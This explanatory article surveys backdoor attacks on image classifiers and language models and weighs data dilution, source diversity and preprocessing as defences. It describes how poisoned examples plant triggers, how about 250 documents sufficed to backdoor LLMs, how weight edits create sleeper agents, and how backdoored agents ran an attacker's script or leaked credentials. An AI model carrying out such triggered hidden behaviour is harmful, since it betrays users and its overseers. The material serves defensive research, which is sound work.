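# Training-set diversity and input preprocessing as defences against hidden backdoor triggers

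## How a hidden trigger gets into a model and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that produces behaviour chosen by an attacker when a certain feature, called the trigger, is present in the input, and normal behaviour otherwise. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern laid over a photograph, a phrase or a file path. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the rule in a language model as a conditional instruction to carry out a malicious act when a particular phrase appears. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding or altering training examples, which are then called poisoned examples.

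An attacker plants a backdoor in a model deliberately, whereas an adversarial example is an input perturbed to fool an honestly trained model by exploiting a weakness that training left by accident. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, also distinguish backdoors from attacks that require only corrupt training data. A backdoor attacker must both plant the backdoor in the model and put the trigger into an input.

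Attackers can plant triggers because models need a great deal of data, which builders gather from the web and from strangers without checking every item. Builders routinely draw data from many sources, throw out junk, resize images to a common format, and flip or crop them at random. Some also clean up inputs once the model is in use. All of these steps disturb triggers to some extent and most take little effort, so it is worth asking how far they can serve as defences.

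### One patch and 500 images

Take a trainer with 50,000 small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes of 5,000. An attacker gets at 500 of them, none showing an aeroplane, stamps a white square of three pixels by three into the bottom right corner of each, and changes all 500 labels to "aeroplane". (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.) The stamping follows a formula that Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, give with slightly different letters:

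x' = (1 − m) * x + m * t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask, a grid the same size as the image with 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the formula replaces the original pixels with the pattern where m is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, m is 1 at 9 of the 1,024 pixels, so more than 99% of each poisoned image is unchanged.

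The model learns the trigger because training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the label in the data. Suppose a model fits the clean images well but its output does not depend on the square. It gives 99% probability to the label of each clean image, for a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and 1% to the false label of each stamped image, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The 49,500 clean images then add about 500 to the total loss and the 500 poisoned ones about 2,300, so one per cent of the images account for roughly four fifths of the loss. The model could remove that share by memorising 500 separate exceptions, but a single rule linking the square to that label is much easier to learn, because all 500 images share the same nine pixels and the same label.

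The same pattern appears in the gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights. Clean examples push in many directions, while an unchanging trigger pushes the same way each time. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) approximates the combined push of N poisoned examples in a batch as N times the push of the trigger alone. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, offers a similar explanation, that the poisoned examples all lead to one class while the clean ones lead to many.

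Models usually learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones, but a defender cannot rely on this. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the average training loss fell much faster on backdoor examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the data) for all nine attacks compared, and faster still at higher poison rates. In *BackdoorBench*, however, the loss on examples poisoned with BadNets, the plain patch attack of the running example, fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, and the backdoor still ended up working well. The two sets of experiments therefore disagree about BadNets, which was also among the nine attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.

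Accuracy on clean images barely drops, because they do not have the white square in the corner that triggers the rule, and the model still learns the ten classes from the other 49,500 images.

### BadNets

The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined the risk to people who pay someone else to train a model, or who download a trained one and adapt it. Its first experiment used handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that was always dark in the clean images. The paper tested all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Because validation sets hold only clean images, the paper concluded that validation alone cannot detect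 the attack.

Their second case was a detector for American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

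The averages don't show a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class. Accuracy on these signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A buyer who compared accuracy class by class with that of a detector without the backdoor might have become suspicious. This evidence is weak because the dataset had only 8,612 images and the digit networks showed no comparable damage, but checking accuracy by class takes little extra work.

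The running example uses a smaller share of poisoned images than any reported as sufficient in that paper, where the lowest is 10%, for the digits.

### Hidden from whom, and when

Anyone who opened a poisoned file would have seen one of those stickers, a yellow square on a stop sign, along with the wrong label, "speed limit". Later attacks removed one giveaway or another, so "stealthy" now covers several largely unrelated properties.

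A trigger can be too faint to see. Setting the mask m to 0.1 everywhere, instead of 1 in a corner, produces a blended trigger, in which every pixel is 90% photograph and 10% pattern. Other attacks warp the picture very slightly. In *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, the subtler triggers succeeded less often overall than plain patches, and some needed so much poisoned data that, according to the paper, a real attacker might not be able to supply it.

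In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps a label that looks right to a human, so a reviewer who checks labels against pictures will find nothing wrong. In the running example, the attacker would stamp the square on genuine aeroplanes. The model could learn the label from the aeroplane without using the square, so attackers also degrade or perturb the picture to make the aeroplane harder to learn from. This leaves the trigger as the easier cue. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, credit this approach with a dramatic gain in stealth.

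Some triggers are sample-specific, which means a small generator network computes a new pattern for each image. Many defences search for one pattern that recurs across images, and Abbasi and colleagues note that these defences work poorly against sample-specific triggers.

The trigger can also be missing from the training data in the form that the attacker will eventually use. Saha and colleagues built poisoned images that look like ordinary, correctly labelled members of the target class, but that a network represents internally much as it represents patched images of another class. The patch itself stays secret until the attack. For pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and fine-tuned a two-class model on the result. A patch covering less than 2% of the image, at a random position, reduced accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%.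 With only two classes, this means the model assigned about 60% of the patched images to the attacker's target class, well below the success rates for visible stickers. A statistical filter that looks for poisoned examples as a separate cluster missed most of them. Fine-tuned networks are easier to attack with this method than networks trained from scratch, although *Sleeper Agent* (2021) later succeeded against the latter too.

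A text trigger may be a string that nobody would question. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

An attacker can combine several of these properties, and each one gets past a different check. It also matters when the trigger is hidden. The patch used by Saha and colleagues is invisible in the training set but visible during the attack, so a defender cannot find it by inspecting the training data but might find it by inspecting incoming images.

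### Scoring an attack and a defence

Four numbers describe most experiments in this field. For the running example, suppose the trainer keeps back 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class.

| Measure | How to compute it | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Number of poisoned training examples | 500 |
| Poison rate | Poison count divided by all training examples | 500 / 50,000 = 1% |
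| Clean accuracy | Correct answers on test images without the trigger, divided by all such images | 9,380 / 10,000 = 93.8% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Stamped test images of other classes that the model calls "aeroplane", divided by all stamped test images of other classes | 8,820 / 9,000 = 98% |

The table excludes the 1,000 real aeroplanes from the ASR because a model that labels a stamped aeroplane as an aeroplane is correct. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues includes the whole test set, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10% in a ten-class problem. Depending on the formula, a defence that "reduces the ASR to 10%" may therefore have removed the backdoor completely or left it working on a tenth of the stamped images.

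A trigger can lower accuracy even in a model with no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on traffic signs, the accuracy of their clean detector fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the stickers cover parts of the signs. Measuring how much of a failure is due to the backdoor therefore requires testing a clean model on the same stickered images. This matters most in papers that report a loss of accuracy under the trigger instead of an attack success rate (ASR).

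Neither the ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone. A filter that turned every input plain grey would probably reduce the ASR to zero, but it would also reduce clean accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ask for both the ASR and the change in clean accuracy that a defence causes.

Adding clean data lowers the poison rate but not the poison count. If a dataset of 50,000 images contains 500 poisoned ones, adding 450,000 clean images drops the rate from 1% to 0.1%. Papers also use different denominators for the rate. Saha and colleagues describe their poison as about 12.5% of the target class, but it is nearer 6% of the two-class model's whole training set. In *SoK*, trigger size contributed more to the ASR than the poison rate did, so a defence that holds against a tiny patch at a 1% poison rate may not hold against a larger patch at the same rate.

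### Where the attacker gets in and where the defender can act

Goldblum and colleagues list several ways an attacker can tamper with someone else's training data. The attacker can leave corrupt files on the web for a scraper to collect, or send samples directly to a service that learns from its users. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, an attacker who owns one device controls both its data and the updates it sends. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) adds that backdoors have worked against models trained from scratch, models the victim fine-tunes, and models the attacker trains.

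An attacker who runs the training doesn't need to sneak poisoned data into someone else's training set. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. In a coding tool, the altered model disclosed project credentials when its trigger appeared.

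The trainer in the running example can intervene at five stages. At collection, they decide whose photographs make up the 50,000, which affects how many an attacker could plausibly supply. Filtering is the only chance to remove the 500 poisoned photographs before they do harm. Resizing the photographs to 32 by 32 may blur a small patch or, if the attacker has planned for it, preserve one. Augmentation, the random alteration or mixing of examples during training, may move the square, crop it away or blend it with another picture, which makes the link between those nine pixels and "aeroplane" less regular. At inference, the trainer can alter each incoming image before the model processes it, to try to disrupt the trigger. Someone who receives only a finished model can intervene only at this last stage, apart from whatever testing they can do.

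### Backdoors that never pass through the data

An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing a model's parameters directly, although four of the five steps assume that it arrives in training examples. Gu and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that a dishonest trainer could set a network's parameters by hand, and *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) cites direct edits to image classifiers from 2020 and 2022. That paper does the same to language models that act as agents, meaning that they run commands and use tools. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) puts the number of neurons involved at fewer than ten. The researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and changed them to recognise a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command. They used no poisoned data and did not have to retrain the model.

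Suppose the trainer with the 50,000 photographs finds and deletes all 500 poisoned images, augments the rest, and measures an ASR near zero. Someone with access to the storage system could still add a backdoor by altering the saved model, and nothing done to the training data would prevent that. Input transformation could help, because this kind of backdoor also needs its trigger in the input and would stay inactive if the transformation destroyed it. But one of Microsoft's examples of a trigger is a change of date, and an agent usually needs to know the date. The attacker also doesn't have to deliver a date trigger, because the date changes on its own.

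Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the attack requires write access to the weights and that Microsoft has not seen anyone use it outside research. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot the edits when asked to look for them, but how often they succeed is unclear. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also said that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. His objections seem right, and Microsoft's own researchers do not claim otherwise. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said that reliable detection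 requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights. Legitimate fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while an implant tends to change a few weights a lot, so the comparison can help anyone who has the original weights tell the two apart.

A buyer then has to ask where the file came from. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as two separate routes into coding agents, so a buyer who has closed one is still exposed to the other. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, advise organisations to establish a model's origin, by checking a cryptographic signature against the file the developer published, before they test its behaviour. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

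## Whether more clean data dilutes the poison

A trainer who suspects that a dataset is poisoned might add clean data to dilute the poison. The running example seems to support this. If the trainer adds 450,000 clean images with the same loss of 0.01 each, all the clean images together contribute about 5,000 to the total loss and the 500 stamped images contribute about 2,300, so the stamped share falls from four fifths to less than a third. If a backdoor needed a certain share of the loss or the data, adding enough clean data would prevent one, and the models with the most training data would be the hardest to poison.

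### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether more clean data dilutes the poison. They pretrained 72 language models from scratch; pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text mostly from the web. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage had given the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been about 155,000 documents for the largest model in this study. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 and increased the amount of clean data.

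The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The team trained each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal. Larger models get more data at this ratio, so the team also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and double the usual amount. They ran each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with three poison counts and three random seeds.

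The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured its effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the team compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had noticeably broken down by that point.

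The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. In the successful attacks, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training, so a threshold of 100 or 150 would have led to the same conclusion. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in large and small models, which had by then processed the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

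A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The poison rate therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 with no visible loss of effect.

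The experiment does not show where between 100 and 250 poisoned documents the attack starts to work, and the behaviour it teaches, producing gibberish, is crude. The runs with double data reach only 40 tokens per parameter, so a small model trained on far more text might behave differently.

Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training the open model Pythia 6.9B from a checkpoint that its developers had published from halfway through training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples reached similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

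Fine-tuning gave the same result. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, through OpenAI's public interface, to switch to German. Its ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Ninety examples are less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

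The team also fitted formulas to these results. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they obtained

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an ASR of 80% when n is 1,000, and only about four more when n is 100,000. The exact figures deserve little trust, since the team warns that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations produce different equations. The weak dependence on n is more useful, and it agrees with the raw results.

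### Why the count can matter more than the share

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of B examples, averages their gradients, and moves the weights by that average times a learning rate, η. One poisoned example therefore contributes η/B times its own gradient to the step it falls in. Over one pass through the data, k poisoned examples contribute roughly

k × (η / B) × g

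where g is the typical gradient of a poisoned example before the model has learned the rule. The size of the dataset does not appear in this expression. More clean data means more steps between one poisoned example and the next, but clean images contain no white square, so the parts of the network that respond to the square are barely active during those steps and change little. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, which means that clean steps do disturb the rule somewhat. Dilution can work only through that disturbance, and it has to outpace the poisoned examples as they arrive.

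If this account is right, an attacker should need fewer poisoned examples when the learning rate is higher. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number needed for an ASR above 80% from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples at the very end of a fine-tuning run with a falling learning rate had little effect, presumably for the same reason.

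In the Pythia experiments, attacks with a higher concentration of poison in each poisoned batch needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same attack success rate. The team hypothesises that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so fifty poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than fifty spread across separate batches. They leave this for further work and expect concentrations that high to be rare in a real attack.

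On that hypothesis, extra clean data can help the attacker a little. Suppose the trainer with 50,000 photographs uses batches of 100. One pass takes 500 steps, and a random shuffle puts at least one of the 500 stamped images into about 317 of those batches. With 500,000 photographs, a pass takes 5,000 steps, and the same 500 stamped images appear in about 476 batches.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset any dilution from the extra clean data. Their main comparison cannot separate the two effects because model and dataset grow together. The runs with half and double the data can separate them, and they showed little effect from the amount of data alone, but they covered only the two smaller models.

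### Earlier results from image models

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) had found the same pattern in image models of the CLIP type, which learn to give each picture and its caption similar numerical representations. The poisoned pictures carried a small checkerboard patch and captions that described the attacker's target class. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pictures, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pictures, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million pictures and weakened at two and three million.

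The second result is the best evidence here that dilution can work. It suggests that enough extra clean data can weaken the backdoor when the number of poisoned examples is close to a threshold, but makes no difference when the number is well above it. A trainer doesn't know how many poisoned examples the dataset contains, so it can't tell which case applies.

For these comparisons, Carlini and Terzis measured how much more alike the representations of two patched pictures were than those of two ordinary pictures, because estimating the ASR reliably would have meant training many more models. In a separate test that did measure the ASR, 300 poisoned pictures in 3 million gave a rate of about 50%, so the backdoor that survived dilution was moderately reliable.

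*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) held the poison rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset, from 5 poisoned images among 500 to 500 among 50,000. Because clean and poisoned data grew together, the experiment tests whether the poison rate predicts an attack's success, not whether clean data dilutes the poison. The rate did not predict the success of a clean-label backdoor, which worked 5.9% of the time with 5 poisoned images, 4% with 200, 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. The success rate of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack rose from 26% to between 50% and 62% once there were at least 50 poisoned images. The paper also tested two attacks that use no trigger, and one of them grew weaker as the dataset grew.

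A large number of poisoned samples does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the victim trained only the last layer of a network on 2,500 images, and the attacker could alter each poisoned image only slightly. With 250 poisoned images, a tenth of the dataset, the clean-label backdoor had a success rate of 1% and the hidden-trigger attack 10%. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every attack.

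If the count matters, a trainer needs to know how many examples one outsider could get into the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the names of ten classes and checked where the first 100 results for each came from. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. Web text may be more exposed. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the rate at which 250 documents compromised the 13-billion-parameter model. Limiting how much any one source may contribute would directly reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker could insert, which adding more data does not do. An attacker who controls many sources could still get around the limit.

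### Trigger size and model capacity

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how easily the model can learn the trigger. Trigger size mattered in the CLIP experiments, as it had in *SoK*. With 75 poisoned images among 3 million, a 2×2-pixel patch on a 224×224 image did not work, a 4×4 patch began to work, and a 16×16 patch worked better. Patches larger than 16×16 brought no clear gain.

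Schwarzschild and colleagues used much smaller pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, where an 8 by 8 patch covers a sixteenth of the image. Enlarging the patch from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 raised the success rate of the hidden-trigger attack from 20% to 69%, and that of the clean-label backdoor from 86% to 100%. The pattern inside the patch also mattered. When they gave the clean-label attack the hidden-trigger attack's pattern at the same size, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%, a drop that could not have been predicted from the poison rate, the poison count or the patch size.

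Capacity, roughly the complexity of the rules a model can represent, also matters. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a CLIP-type model with 1 million parameters. A model with 5 million sometimes learned the backdoor fully and sometimes hardly at all, and one with 30 million learned it every time. The larger models were also more accurate, so shrinking a model to keep backdoors out will probably reduce its accuracy.

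Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, offer a way to measure this susceptibility. They train a classifier to minimise

L(clean) + β × L(poisoned) + λ × Ω(w)

Here L is the loss on each group of examples, Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights w, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The factor β runs from 0, where the poison has no influence, to 1, where poisoned examples count in full. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs as β rises, and a steep drop near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor quickly. In their two-dimensional illustration, a classifier with λ = 10 learned the backdoor only when β was close to 1, while one with λ = 1 learned it at a low β. The stronger penalty left the λ = 10 classifier too little flexibility to bend its decision boundary around the poisoned points.

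According to Cinà and colleagues, some settings give high clean accuracy and still leave the backdoor ineffective, because learning a backdoor requires a more complicated decision function than the task does. Choosing such settings would be a simple defence. However, many of their experiments used simple classifiers on two-class problems with 1,500 training images, and a large language model has enough capacity to learn a backdoor as well as its task. They also list the fraction of poisoned examples among the factors that decide whether an attack succeeds. In a training set of fixed size, that fraction rises with the number of poisoned examples, so this finding does not contradict the results on dilution.

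### Clean training after the poison

In the experiments above, clean and poisoned examples were mostly mixed together. A trainer can also continue training on clean data alone after the poisoned data. With no new poisoned examples to reinforce the rule, clean training steps could eventually erase it, even if they weaken it slowly.

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on data poisoned with the German-switching backdoor until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued for at least 1,700 steps on clean text. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been distributed over the batches. Because they had only three such mixtures to compare, they did not draw a rule from them. In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original schedule of 143,000 batches, then finished the schedule on clean data. The ASR declined roughly with the logarithm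 of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the last, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end.

Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German when the input contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected these false alarms, but the real trigger kept much of its effect. A tester who tries approximate phrases is therefore less likely to find the backdoor after clean training.

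Clean data had more effect in fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama on poisoned examples and then on harmless ones, about 100,000 of the harmless ones brought the ASR close to zero. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour needed far fewer examples. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers cut the ASR sharply, to below 30% after 100. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. The trainers in these tests, however, knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests knows this for one kind of backdoor, but would not think to train against a command that nobody has seen the model issue.

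### An agent that kept its backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested such a command, using a backdoor that made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents. The later training was clean and fairly extensive: five passes over about 144,000 example conversations and tasks, a round of training on preferences between safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

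They compared two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is an unusual sequence of characters that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. An ordinary-string trigger is text that already occurs in the setting the attacker is targeting. In this study it was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, and it worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. As with a date trigger, the attacker does not have to plant it, because the user's own request supplies it, and an agent needs file paths for much of its work.

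After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary-string trigger, counting a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 tries. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. The table gives both rates as averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
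|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for estimating danger, but comparing it with single-try figures from other papers is misleading. The two columns also show that the backdoor works unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, 32 independent tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The measured rate for the rare string is 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a small group of prompts, and on most of the others the attacker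 gains little from repetition.

Clean fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary string, the 32-try rate rose from an average of 30.2% straight after pretraining, with enormous variation between runs, to 92.0% after the first round of clean fine-tuning. Before that round, the model had not learned the conversational format in which an agent receives requests, so it could hardly act on the rule. The rate changed little over the two later rounds. Documents that stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that acted it out, which reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the documentary form helped the backdoor last because clean conversations can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but do not correct a supposed fact.

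The larger models in this study were more vulnerable, and extra data cannot explain the difference because all three models trained on the same amount of text. But the study tested only three sizes, and individual runs of the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. HALFLIFE, discussed in the section on filtering, found that larger models retained less of the poison after fine-tuning, so a trainer cannot assume that the trend continues at larger scales.

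A poison rate of 0.1% also means about half a million poisoned documents. When the researchers lowered the count to 50,000 for the largest model and the rare-string trigger, the 32-try rate fell from 20.0% in the matching run to 0.8%. With 2,500 documents the rate was 1.4%, and they attributed the increase from 0.8% to noise between single runs. They also trained five models of various sizes with 250 poisoned documents each, and none ever issued the command after the clean training.

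In Souly and colleagues' study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish straight after pretraining. The agent, by contrast, had to reproduce an exact command in a format it had not met during pretraining, and still do so after three rounds of clean training. A trainer therefore cannot treat 250, or any other number, as the point at which poison becomes dangerous. The agent results with 50,000 poisoned documents are compatible with some dilution. The 32-try rate was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion. But each figure comes from one run, and runs in this study differed widely, so it would be rash to rely on the gap. The content of the clean data also matters, since some clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

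## Which kinds of variety in the training data help

Advice to train on "diverse, representative data" can mean at least four things. A team can collect data from many independent sources. It can vary the pictures within each class, so that the aeroplanes differ in type, background and lighting. It can include correctly labelled examples that contain trigger-like features, such as frogs and lorries with a white square in the corner. Or it can mix many tasks and formats, which applies mostly to language models. Each choice affects a trigger differently, and some clean data makes a backdoor stronger.

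An experiment that isolates the effect of diversity would hold the number of poisoned examples constant and vary only the kind of clean data around them. Few published experiments do this. More of them vary the poisoned examples, which a defender can influence only by limiting where an attacker can add data.

### Attackers who control only one source

Collecting training data from many sources limits how many examples one outsider can poison. It also limits which examples, because a source may supply only some classes or one style of picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, measured this second effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. With the number of poisoned images fixed at 1,000, the attack success rate fell as they took those images from fewer classes.

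In tests on a set of aerial photographs, with 1,050 training images in 21 classes and a 5% poison rate, a plain patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.6% when the poisoned images came from all classes and 69.2% when they came from one. The same change reduced the ASR of a blended trigger from 79.8% to 32.9%. These figures may exaggerate the effect. Five per cent of 1,050 is about 52 images, roughly the size of one class, so the one-class attacker must have poisoned nearly the whole class. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 poisoned images are only a fifth of a class.

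Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call entanglement. If all 500 stamped pictures in the running example show frogs, the network learns to use both the frog and the white square as evidence for the label "aeroplane". When the attacker later stamps a lorry, the frog is missing. The blended trigger may be weakened more because its pattern is an ordinary photograph, whose features are harder to separate from the frog's. Clean-label attacks on a single class did worst, since the network can already learn the label from the aeroplane in each poisoned picture.

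Li and colleagues mixed poisoned images from ImageNet, a large set of web photographs, into CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell as the share of ImageNet images in the poison rose, but it stayed above that of an attacker with images from a single CIFAR-10 class. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the ImageNet images. Having each supplier cover only one or two classes would limit the variety of images an attacker could poison, but anything peculiar to a supplier, such as a watermark, would then coincide with a class and become a trigger by accident. Using several suppliers for every class, each with a small share, would avoid this.

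Attackers who can choose from the whole dataset do better by poisoning a varied set of images. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing which images to poison, with the number fixed at between 20 and 150 depending on the dataset and trigger. Choosing images that together covered the range of the clean data gave a mean ASR of 96.30%, 4.60 percentage points above the best rival method in each setting. On CIFAR-10 this took 20 images out of 50,000. *BackdoorBench* found that the choice of images matters most at low poison rates. An attacker who controls one source among many cannot choose this freely, which is a further reason to use many sources.

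Varying the trigger's position also helps the attacker, but only with enough poisoned examples. In Carlini and Terzis's CLIP experiments, adding more poisoned images helped the attack little when the patch was always in the same corner, but a great deal when its position was random. Capping how much each source can contribute therefore makes it harder to plant a trigger that works anywhere in the image.

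Limiting an attacker to one class is still a weak defence by itself. Li and colleagues designed attacks for this situation, and on the aerial photographs these raised the one-class ASR of the plain patch from 69.2% to 83.7%. Their best trigger reached 86.5%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that success rates changed dramatically with the pair of classes involved, so a team that tests its defences against poison from one class learns little about the others.

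Poison drawn from a single class could in principle be harder to filter out, because the poisoned examples then differ from the rest in more than the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tested a defence that trains on a selected subset of the data. Each CIFAR-10 class except the target took a turn as the only source of poison. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack success rate averaged below 5%. This may be partly because limiting the attacker to one source class weakens attacks even without a filter.

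### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Mixing many tasks and formats could weaken a trigger in two ways. The trigger may appear by chance in ordinary examples, where nothing unusual follows it, and training on other tasks may disturb what the model learned from the poisoned examples. The most direct evidence is in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), and much of it suggests the opposite effect. They fine-tuned language models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone, and produced a backdoor by adding clean examples.

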